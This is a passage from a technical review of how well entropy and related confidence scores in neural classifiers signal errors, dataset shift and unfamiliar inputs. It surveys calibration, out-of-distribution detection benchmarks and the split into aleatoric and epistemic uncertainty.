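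Entropy can rise even as calibration error grows. Suppose blur cuts a network's accuracy from 90% to 50% and its mean confidence from 92% to 70%. Over-confidence has grown from 2 points to 20, but the network is also much less certain, so its mean entropy has almost certainly risen. That rise is a usable sign that something has changed, but a poor measure of the error rate. Anyone who estimates the error rate from the network's confidence will expect 30% errors and get 50%.

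Ensembles did best on most measures, and their advantage was largest on badly damaged images. Ovadia and colleagues tried up to 50 members and found that five gave most of the gain. To check whether ensembles do better just because they are bigger, they doubled the number of filters in single networks, which improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high levels of damage. The advantage more likely comes from the members disagreeing about damaged images. On the newsgroup posts, only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the shifted data.

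There were exceptions. On MNIST, SVI had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but did better than every other method under strong shift, where its entropy was higher. On the advertisements, dropout had the best median calibration error (0.085), and the ensemble (0.100) was no better than the ordinary network (0.097). The ensemble's log loss was still much lower than the ordinary network's (0.552 against 0.788).

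The study also contains some evidence on individual errors. If confidence ranks predictions well, few of those above a given confidence should be wrong. On damaged photographs, ensembles and dropout were more accurate than the other methods at high confidence. On the advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) into parts, including reliability, which measures how far the probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and resolution, which measures how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes. Most of the deterioration came from reliability, so the probabilities drifted from the observed frequencies faster than the model lost its ability to tell likely clicks from unlikely ones.

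### Why a correction fitted to clean data wears off

Temperature scaling is the most common repair for a badly calibrated classifier. It divides every logit by one number T, the temperature:

p = softmax(z / T)

An engineer picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images held back from training. A T above 1 makes every output less certain but doesn't change how the labels rank by probability, so accuracy stays the same.

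The weakness is that a single temperature T, fitted to clean images, is used for every kind of corruption. In the example with two normal distributions, the right temperature was 1 before the noise was added and 4 afterward, and the second value could not have been estimated from any amount of clean data.

Ovadia and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling works on clean data and small shifts, but methods that account for uncertainty about the model itself beat it by a wide margin as the shift grows. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the median calibration error by 61% compared with an ordinary network, but the upper quartile by only 38%. On the advertising data, it raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113.

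Temperature scaling does even less for the ranking of errors. With two labels, dividing all logits by the same number leaves the inputs in the same order of entropy, so a doctor who reviews the least certain tenth of the scans will get the same scans as before. With more labels the order can change somewhat, but the temperature is still the same for every image. Temperature scaling can therefore improve mean entropy and still leave every confident mistake among the most confident answers.

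### Newer and larger models

In more recent work, Hekler and colleagues found that some newer networks are under-confident on clean photographs. They also tested six networks on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs altered by 19 types of corruption at five severities. Calibration error rose with each step in severity, as in 2019, for a ResNet and two earlier-generation transformers (ViT and Swin). For ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, it fell as the images got worse, even though accuracy dropped.

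Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy in both groups, but from different starting points. ConvNeXt begins with an accuracy of 86% and a mean confidence of perhaps 77%. If some corruption took these to 70% and 68%, the gap would shrink from 9 points to 2, even though accuracy had fallen by 16 points and confidence by only 9. A small calibration error on damaged images can therefore be partly luck, because the initial under-confidence offsets the slower fall in confidence. The newer networks still show a real improvement, since their confidence shifted less relative to accuracy than that of the older ones, and ConvNeXt remained under-confident even under severe damage.

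Temperature scaling makes an under-confident network more certain on all inputs, because the best temperature for it on clean data is below 1. This cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it also removes the under-confidence that would have limited overconfidence on corrupted images. With EVA, calibration error was higher with temperature scaling than without it, by 0.018 at the fourth severity level and 0.034 at the fifth.

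The favourable pattern may not hold in other fields. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the images in 15 ways. Calibration error rose with classification error in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar pictures rather than from the networks' design.

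*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for pretraining. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a new scanner, a different hospital population or another region, but not on corruption that increases in steps. Classifiers built on large pretrained networks (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE) were better calibrated after the change than classifiers trained from scratch, and a check on model size suggested that pretraining was the reason. Averaging three models improved calibration further.

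They also improved calibration after the shift by adding photographs of textures, which had nothing to do with the task, to the images used for choosing T in temperature scaling. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough. Presumably the textures raise T because a network can't be right about them. Adding them sometimes worsened calibration on familiar images, and often made calibration worse for ensembles.

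As in earlier work, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that calibration error rose steeply and accuracy collapsed as the researchers added simulated cloud or sensor noise, this time in models pretrained on satellite images. Motion blur did little harm to either. The paper also compares how models rank on clean images and under cloud, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. For calibration, τ was 0.07 at medium severity and 0.04 at the highest, so a model's calibration rank on clean images barely predicts its rank under cloud. The ranking by accuracy held up better under medium cloud (0.39), but not under sensor noise (0.05).

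These studies measure calibration error, not entropy. They support the view that confidence still falls more slowly than accuracy in most models, but they don't establish how much entropy rises in the newer ones.

A small change in mean confidence could also hide large, nearly cancelling changes on individual questions. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) separates questions by whether a model answered them correctly on clean images. As corruption increased, support for the correct option fell on the questions the model had got right, most of all under blur, and rose on those it had got wrong. The paper attributes the apparent gains to instability, since severe corruption can push a wrong answer toward the right one by accident.

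### When the most certain answers are the least accurate

Under ordinary corruption, entropy can indicate fairly well which predictions are more likely to be wrong, even when a network is wrong most of the time. In *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee and colleagues (2024) took 50,000 ImageNet images with the strongest level of Gaussian noise and divided them into groups, partly by entropy. By their counts, the network correctly classified about 46% of the 6,392 low-entropy images but only 11% of the other 43,608. Most images had high entropy when overall accuracy was about 15%, and low-entropy answers were four times as likely to be right as high-entropy ones, though still more likely wrong than right.

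The ranking reversed on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of landscapes. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. In the test images, the background is unrelated to the type of bird. Bird type and background together define four groups. Lee and colleagues split the group on which the network did worst into quarters by entropy, and the quarter with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy.

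They also scored the ranking as a whole, using the area under the risk–coverage curve. Images are accepted one by one, from lowest entropy to highest, and the score is the average of the error rates among the images accepted so far at each step. Lower is better. A random order gives the group's overall error rate, which was 35% before any adaptation. At that error rate, a perfect ranking would score about 7% and the worst possible one about 72%. Entropy scored 56.3%. If that score comes from the same unadapted network, as seems likely, entropy ranked these errors considerably worse than chance.

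A small calculation shows how a misleading feature can do this. Suppose a model adds up evidence for "waterbird" in log-odds. A background of land counts for about −3, because in training the odds were 19 to 1 against a waterbird there, and ln 19 is 2.9. The bird's shape counts for anything from 0, if the bird is hard to make out, to +4, if it is unmistakably a duck. Now show the model two waterbirds on land:

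| Evidence from shape | Evidence from background | Total | Answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 (clear) | −3 | +1 | waterbird, 73% (right) | 0.84 bits |
| +1 (unclear) | −3 | −2 | landbird, 88% (wrong) | 0.53 bits |

A clear bird conflicts with the background, so the model answers correctly but with less confidence. When the bird is unclear, little evidence opposes the background, and the model is confident and wrong. Within this group, low entropy therefore mostly indicates that the model has followed the background. For waterbirds on water, the bird and the background support the same answer, and low entropy goes with correct answers as usual. Entropy depends only on the total evidence, so it can't show which feature that evidence came from.

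Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the network are consistent with this account. Among answers with extremely low entropy, the correct ones depended mainly on the bird and the wrong ones more on the background. Lee and colleagues therefore built a score that tests for shape directly. They cut the image into patches, shuffle them so that the bird is no longer recognisable, and measure how far the probability of the predicted label drops. If it hardly drops, the network did not need the bird. This score reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve to 14.75%.

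The reversal matters for *test-time adaptation*, in which a network keeps adjusting to unlabelled inputs while in use. A well-known method, Tent, adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its outputs, on the assumption that more certain answers are better. On the most severely corrupted ImageNet images, Tent raised a ResNet-50's mean accuracy from 18.0% to 43.1%. On the worst group in Waterbirds, it reduced accuracy from 64.9% to 54.1% because it reinforced the reliance on backgrounds. Two later methods, EATA and SAR, exclude high-entropy images as untrustworthy, but they did slightly worse than Tent, at 52.4% and 53.4%. Average accuracy over the whole Waterbirds test set fell only slightly, from 83.2% to between 82.4% and 83.0%, so checking only the average would miss the drop in the worst group.

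## Can entropy separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones?

Unlike a corrupted photograph, an image from an unknown class has no correct label for the network to find. A system that might receive such images therefore needs an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to reject them.

A detector consists of a score s(x), which should be higher for less familiar inputs, and a threshold λ. It rejects x if s(x) ≥ λ and otherwise keeps the classifier's answer. An engineer can set λ from familiar data alone, as in FPR@95, but can't tell from those data how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will fail to reject.

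### Four scores from one set of logits

The cheapest scores need only a single pass through the classifier. Two of them use the softmax probabilities, and treat low confidence or high entropy as a sign of unfamiliarity. A detector can also use the logits directly. The *maximum logit* is the highest raw score before softmax, and tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. The *energy* combines all the logits:

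E(x) = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Large logits make the energy strongly negative, so a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top label links three of the scores:

ln(confidence) = maximum logit + energy

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses this link to explain why confidence can miss unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit but a lower energy, so the two partly cancel in the sum. In the paper's example, a network has a confidence of 1.00 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

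The scores can disagree in either direction, as these three invented inputs to a three-label network show:

| Logits | Confidence | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 4) | 0.995 | 0.05 bits | 10 | −10.0 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 0.995 | 0.05 bits | 6 | −6.0 |
| (10, 9.5, 4) | 0.62 | 0.97 bits | 10 | −10.5 |

Subtracting 4 from each logit in the row above gives (6, 0, 0). This leaves confidence and entropy unchanged, but the maximum logit and the energy both indicate a less familiar input. With (10, 9.5, 4), two labels fit almost equally well, so entropy is high, but by energy this input is the most familiar of the three. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) attributes the difference to the lower-ranked logits. When these are high, the input looks more familiar by energy and less familiar by confidence, while the maximum logit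 ignores them. The best treatment of these logits varied by model.

Near-ties between labels are common when a network has many similar classes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) notes that a familiar image can have low confidence on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, because similar classes split the probability. It recommends using the maximum logit instead of confidence. The choice hardly matters with only ten classes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports average AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 0.901 for confidence and 0.902 for the maximum logit.

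Training doesn't directly reward a network for having larger logits on familiar inputs, since only the differences between logits affect the log loss. Their size is more likely informative because of the filtering that Pearce and colleagues described, in which unfamiliar images contain fewer of the patterns that the network responds to.

### How well the scores do on benchmarks

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed confidence as the score that later methods should have to beat. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They treated catching errors and catching unfamiliar inputs as two related problems and tested confidence on both. These are some of their results for unfamiliar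 inputs:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| MNIST digits | Printed letters | 0.85 | 92% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 0.61 | 93% |

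The digit network was 91% confident on pure noise, but its confidence was higher on real digits than on noise 90% of the time. A score can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is useless as a probability, provided someone sets the threshold from familiar data. The weblogs were the hardest to separate from familiar text, since they are closer in style to newspaper prose than tweets are.

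Hendrycks and Gimpel report in a footnote that they also tried the KL divergence of the output from a uniform distribution, and that its results were highly correlated with those of confidence. That divergence equals log K minus the entropy, so it separates inputs exactly as well as entropy does, and the experiment was in effect an early test of entropy as a detector.

Researchers have since proposed many more scores. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different recipes. SCALE, which rescales the network's internal activations before computing a score, had the best average rank. Confidence was among the lower-ranked detectors. No detector was best for every network. The kind of unfamiliar data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and training recipe explained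 another 21%, more than either the detector or the recipe explained alone. An engineer therefore can't assume that the best detector on a published benchmark will also be the best on another model.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores, several of them forms of entropy. For convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did best on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. On more distant images, the best scores mostly used the geometry of the network's last-layer features. For transformers, the best scores mostly measured how badly a simple model of familiar images' features reconstructs those of a new image. Entropy-type scores were seldom the best at finding unfamiliar images, though they did lead at finding errors.

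### Uncertainty about the label is a different quantity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores can't fix the underlying problem. Entropy measures uncertainty about which of the known labels fits. A detector needs to know whether the input came from the training distribution at all, and a classifier has no reason to learn that. Bayes' rule makes the gap explicit. If a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, the odds that x is one of them are

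π p_out(x) / ((1 − π) p_in(x))

where p_in and p_out are the probability densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The label probabilities, which are all that a classifier estimates, don't appear in this formula.

Li and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small network trained to tell cars from trucks. When shown photographs of dogs, it confidently labeled them trucks, and its confidence on the dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. The features that separate trucks from cars evidently occur in dogs too. With two labels, confidence determines entropy, so no threshold on either can separate the dogs from the trucks.

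The mismatch causes errors in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images. They count as familiar because they come from the same dataset as the training images, but the models were, rightly, much less certain about them than about other familiar images. Logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the thousand training classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

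Conversely, many unfamiliar images have low entropy. On pictures of striped textures, all the logit-based scores performed about as well as guessing. Li and colleagues also tested 14 ImageNet models on ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for confidence and above 60% for entropy, maximum logit and energy. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR@95 of 66.5% would catch about 34 of them and raise 495 false alarms, so about one alarm in sixteen would be correct.

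Larger models were better at rejecting unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-OOD, a small ResNet-18 accepted 83% to 86% of the unfamiliar images as familiar, depending on the score, while the largest model, a transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 45% to 56%. Some of the gain from pretraining may come from the "unfamiliar" classes having been included in the pretraining data. ImageNet-OOD draws on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and Li and colleagues found a jump in AUROC for models pretrained on that collection.

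Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could never do, to see how much of the remaining error was avoidable. Even with the largest model, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. They call this shortfall irreducible, but that strictly holds only for linear detectors, since a more flexible one might find differences that a linear one misses. The result is still consistent with Pearce and colleagues' finding that feature overlap accounts for most of entropy's shortfall from a perfect score.

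Modelling the familiar inputs directly doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the odds also depend on p_out. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs assigns the same density to −2 and +2, although nearly all inputs near −2 are familiar. Ranking inputs by this density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centered far below 0 assigns lower density to larger values and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC.

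### Teaching a network to be uncertain

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly on unrelated images (the outliers), is meant to make entropy a better detector. It adds a second term, weighted by α, to the usual loss:

loss = log loss on labelled images + α × cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the output on outliers

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, with α = 0.5 and everyday photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of unfamiliar classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. The network also became less accurate on familiar images. Outlier exposure cut accuracy by more than 10% on inputs that had changed without changing class, such as corrupted photographs and pictures of the same ten classes from other collections. Training a network to be uncertain about a wide range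 of images evidently also affects images it could otherwise have labelled correctly. This complicates the use of entropy to judge robustness, because the network with the more responsive entropy was less robust.

Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it was trained to recognise.

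Another proposal uses only the part of the entropy that reflects *epistemic uncertainty*, or uncertainty about which model is right. Li and colleagues object that this part shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. They took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples, the range of plausible weights narrowed and the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching the performance of a single best set of weights.

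The experiment doesn't answer this question for whole networks. Enough data will almost completely determine the weights of one linear layer, but a deep network can have many weight settings that give the same outputs on every familiar input and different outputs elsewhere. More familiar data won't necessarily remove those differences.

### A robust model hides harmless changes

Li and colleagues also argue that the better a model handles a covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct labels don't, the harder it is to detect the shift from its entropy. Engineers design networks to ignore such changes. Convolutional layers respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears in the image, and training on altered copies of an image teaches a network to give the same output for all of them. If this works perfectly, a photograph taken at night produces the same probabilities as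 one of the same scene taken by day, and therefore the same entropy.

An experiment with language shows how this affects the reading of benchmark scores. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training data, Multi-NLI, cover many genres, and its accuracy on them was 96.3%. On SNLI, a dataset of image captions, entropy had an FPR@95 of 95.7%. A detector that rejected a random 5% of all inputs would score 95%, so entropy was no help at all. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model can be right about captions, and where it is, low entropy is appropriate. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia and is a different task, the figure for entropy was 82.7%. (The paper's main text gives more than 92% for QNLI, but its table has 83% to 88% across the four scores.)

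An engineer who needs to know when night has fallen should therefore measure a property of the inputs, such as their average brightness. A rise in entropy would instead indicate that the network has failed to ignore the darkness.

### Errors or unfamiliarity?

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), by contrast, supports using entropy for this task. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, an introduction to the field, states that "the premier method for out of distribution detection should be model uncertainty" because it directly measures what a model knows, and lists confidence and entropy as scores for classifiers. In one example, a network is trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing, and entropy separates the two with an AUROC of 0.97. Although this task is easy, Valdenegro-Toro acknowledges both failures that Li and colleagues describe. Some malformed digits had high entropy, and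 some clothes had very low entropy.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple scores such as confidence remain highly competitive. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a medical-imaging benchmark in which no score beat confidence across all sources of failure. A flawed benchmark can also produce a poor result. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used test included images from a training class among its "unfamiliar" images, and that fixing this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Like Li and colleagues, the paper still finds a gap between detectors trained only on familiar data and those given access to the unfamiliar data.

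Much of the disagreement comes down to what a detector is for. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three scores separate different groups of images (figures are AUROCs):

| Score | Right from wrong answers on familiar images | Unfamiliar from correctly classified | Unfamiliar from misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Distance to nearest training features (KNN) | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
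| Statistics of activations in many layers (GRAM) | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

By Li and colleagues' standard, GRAM is the best of the three, because its score doesn't depend on whether the network classified a familiar image correctly. That also makes the score no better than guessing at identifying the network's mistakes on familiar images. *VOLTA* (2026) describes a similar trade-off from earlier work, in which many methods that beat confidence at OOD detection were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

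Confidence doesn't separate unfamiliar scans from misclassified familiar ones, but this doesn't matter to a hospital that wants to avoid wrong diagnoses, since a doctor should look at both. Errors on familiar inputs also matter in other fields. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector that fails to learn a particular sign because its developers tuned the training for the best overall score. A filter that only rejects unfamiliar images would still accept images of that sign.

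Catching errors is therefore the fairer test when the aim is to decide which answers to trust. Entropy-type scores also do better on it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that confidence and a generalized form of entropy were best at catching errors on familiar images, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Some of the failures that Li and colleagues report also don't count as failures on this test. High entropy on a photograph with several valid labels is a reasonable warning that the network's single answer may not be the expected one, and low entropy is appropriate on a caption that the model judges correctly.

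Judging entropy by whether it detects errors, rather than unfamiliar inputs, doesn't change the result for the dogs that the network confidently called trucks or for the striped textures. Every answer to an image from an unknown class is wrong, so low entropy on such an image is a failure by either test. The error test is also the wrong one for deciding when to collect new training data, because a model can do well for a while on a population that nobody has checked it on.

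### Intensive-care patients

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested uncertainty scores on a task where no new classes can appear. The models used the first 48 hours of an intensive-care patient's data to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The data came from two databases of American patients, MIMIC-III (about 21,000 stays) and eICU (about 38,000 stays). The models included single networks, ensembles and Bayesian networks, and the scores included confidence, entropy and measures of disagreement. Most models predicted deaths about equally well, with AUROCs near 0.84.

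The researchers then left one group of patients at a time out of the training data and checked whether uncertainty was higher for that group. The groups included elective admissions, Black patients, and people with epilepsy or kidney failure. The scores detected only newborns, whose measurements differed most from everyone else's. Two methods that model the patients' data directly, without predicting deaths, also did poorly on many groups, but their failures were less severe, notably on elective admissions.

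A plausible explanation for the elective admissions is that with two labels, entropy depends only on the predicted risk. About 13% of the MIMIC-III patients died, and a prediction of 13% has an entropy of 0.56 bits. Patients admitted for planned surgery are usually at lower risk, and a prediction of 3% has an entropy of 0.19 bits. If a model trained without elective patients correctly predicts a lower risk for them, its entropy will be lower for them than for the patients it was trained on.

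For these groups, too, failing to detect them doesn't necessarily mean missing errors, since the predictions may still have been good. That defence is much weaker for corrupted data. Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set. For most of the models, the AUROC for detecting the corrupted records fell as the factor grew and ended far below 0.5, so these records looked more trustworthy than the originals, much as the theory of ReLU networks predicts. The two methods that model the data directly and two of the Bayesian approaches did not have this problem. However, one of those Bayesian approaches, Bayes by Backprop, predicted deaths poorly, with AUROCs of only 0.63 and 0.61.

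## Does splitting entropy into two kinds of uncertainty improve the signal?

If a photograph shows a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse on it, a classifier's uncertainty is aleatoric, because two labels are valid and more training wouldn't settle which one to give. Its uncertainty about an object it has never seen is epistemic, because other data could reduce it. The classifier can output (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so entropy can't distinguish them. Researchers therefore look at how much several plausible models disagree.

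### How the split works

Suppose M models give the outputs q₁, …, q_M for the same input, and let q̄ be their average. The entropy of the average is

H(q̄) = −Σₖ q̄ₖ log q̄ₖ = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ qₘₖ log q̄ₖ

For each model, the inner sum (with its minus sign) is the expected log loss of predicting q̄ when the labels follow qₘ. As before, such a loss equals an entropy plus a KL divergence, so

H(q̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(qₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(qₘ ‖ q̄)

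The average entropy of the members is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member to believe, and researchers interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. The average divergence is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It is zero only if all members agree, and researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

The average entropy is a conditional entropy, usually written H(Y|Θ). It is conditioned on the model, Θ, for one fixed input, so it differs from the H(Y|X) in the OECD's catalogue.

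Here are three cases with two members and two labels (in bits):

| Outputs of the two members | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Splitting entropy separates the first two cases, which total entropy can't do. It doesn't help with the third case if both members are confidently wrong, like the network that called dogs trucks. Total entropy is small in that case, so both parts must be small too.

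### Where the members come from

A deep network has far too many plausible settings of its weights to average over them all, so engineers average over a sample. An ensemble of M networks needs M training runs and M passes for every input. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that this computation usually limits ensembles to five or ten members. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run but still needs multiple passes for every input. The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network, fits a normal distribution around its weights that is narrower in directions where the loss rises steeply, and samples new weights from that distribution.

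Small ensembles limit what the split can show. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of ensemble members. With two members, it can't exceed 1 bit, even if there are a thousand labels.

They also found a less obvious limit on how much of a confident prediction's entropy can count as epistemic. Suppose five members have an average output of (0.98, 0.02), with a total entropy of 0.14 bits. Their probabilities for the second label must add up to 0.1. They disagree most if one member gives that label 0.1 and the other four give it 0, but even then the average entropy is 0.09 bits and the mutual information is only 0.05. At least about two-thirds of the total therefore counts as aleatoric, whatever the real cause. With fifty members, the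 average would be the same if one were certain of the second label and the rest were certain of the first, and all 0.14 bits would count as epistemic.

Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this range. Christensen and colleagues trained networks of 4 to 41 million parameters on MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out three classes to serve as unfamiliar inputs. For the largest networks, mutual information made up only about 20% of the total. Adding members raised that share, but the researchers don't think the limit is the only reason it was low.

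### How different are the two estimates?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is the broadest test. It scored 18 methods built on the same pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and 19 built on a different network for CIFAR-10, on 13 tasks. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions for each image, so their total entropy can be split into average entropy and mutual information. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between these two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Ranking the images by either part therefore gives much the same order.

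Some correlation is expected, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so the models have had less training on them. The researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

A high correlation would matter less if mutual information were still better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, the task it is meant for. To test this, Mucsányi and colleagues had each method separate clean ImageNet photographs from moderately corrupted ones. They tried up to 14 ways of turning a method's predictions into one score, and the best score was often not a measure of disagreement. With its best score, a network with a shared body and several output layers did better than the other eleven methods, but with mutual information, the score that the split prescribes, it did no better than an ordinary network.

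Corrupted photographs are a questionable test of epistemic uncertainty because blur also makes an image more ambiguous, which should raise average entropy. Christensen and colleagues used classes missing from the training data, which don't have this problem, and average entropy still often detected the unfamiliar images better than mutual information did.

Average entropy is also meant to identify ambiguous images. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues compared each method's best score with the spread of labels that people gave, and nearly all the rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46. The exception was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. Its score was unrelated to human disagreement but was the best at detecting the corrupted photographs, although it had been tuned on that level of corruption and its lead vanished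 at the next level. Its correlation with the ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore suggest building a separate score for each kind of uncertainty instead of splitting one score.

As the corruption of the ImageNet photographs increased, accuracy fell below 25%. The benchmark's most encouraging result is that the AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones still stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-10, however, the ranking deteriorated along with accuracy. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's greater variety may explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

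A stable AUROC doesn't make the accepted answers safe, because AUROC doesn't measure how common errors are. If three-quarters of all answers are wrong, many of those that pass a threshold will be wrong too. The result also doesn't support splitting the entropy. On clean ImageNet photographs, most methods came within 0.014 of the ordinary network's AUROC for ranking errors. On corrupted images, ensembles do better mainly in accuracy and calibration, and averaging their predictions provides that advantage without splitting the entropy.

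### Is mutual information the right measure?

Wimmer and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the measures themselves. They describe what a model has learned as a distribution over θ, the unknown probability that the label is positive. If the model has learned nothing, every θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and epistemic uncertainty should be at its highest. Yet the split gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 of epistemic. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when θ is equally likely to be exactly 0 or exactly 1, even though a model in that state has learned that the input fully determines the label. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

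They also argue that epistemic uncertainty shouldn't change when the plausible values of θ all move by the same amount. Moving them from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85 raises the mutual information, but only from 0.039 to 0.043 bits. (Wimmer and colleagues print 0.08 for the second figure, nearly twice what the formula gives.) The objection is correct, but the change in this example is too small to matter much in practice.

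Their objection to the aleatoric part is more serious. This part is the average entropy of models that may all be wrong, so it depends on how much the models have learned. When the researchers increased the share of CIFAR-10 used for training from 1% to 100%, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell, although the photographs were just as ambiguous as before. The split also depended on the method. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. Total uncertainty rose with both methods they tried, but almost all of the increase was epistemic with the Laplace approximation, while the ensemble divided it between the two parts.

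Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cover too many different quantities. For example, "aleatoric" can mean the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, or the entropy that would remain after the model had unlimited data. The average entropy is at best an estimate of this remaining entropy, and mutual information is at best an estimate of how far entropy would fall with unlimited data. Both estimates can be poor, because a model with little data has to simulate future data from its own inaccurate predictions. The researchers found large errors even in very simple models that allowed exact calculation.

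Mutual information works well for choosing which examples to label next, and it beats total entropy at this task. Bickford Smith and colleagues think this is because it tracks how much the next few labels would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, not how much entropy would remain in the long run.

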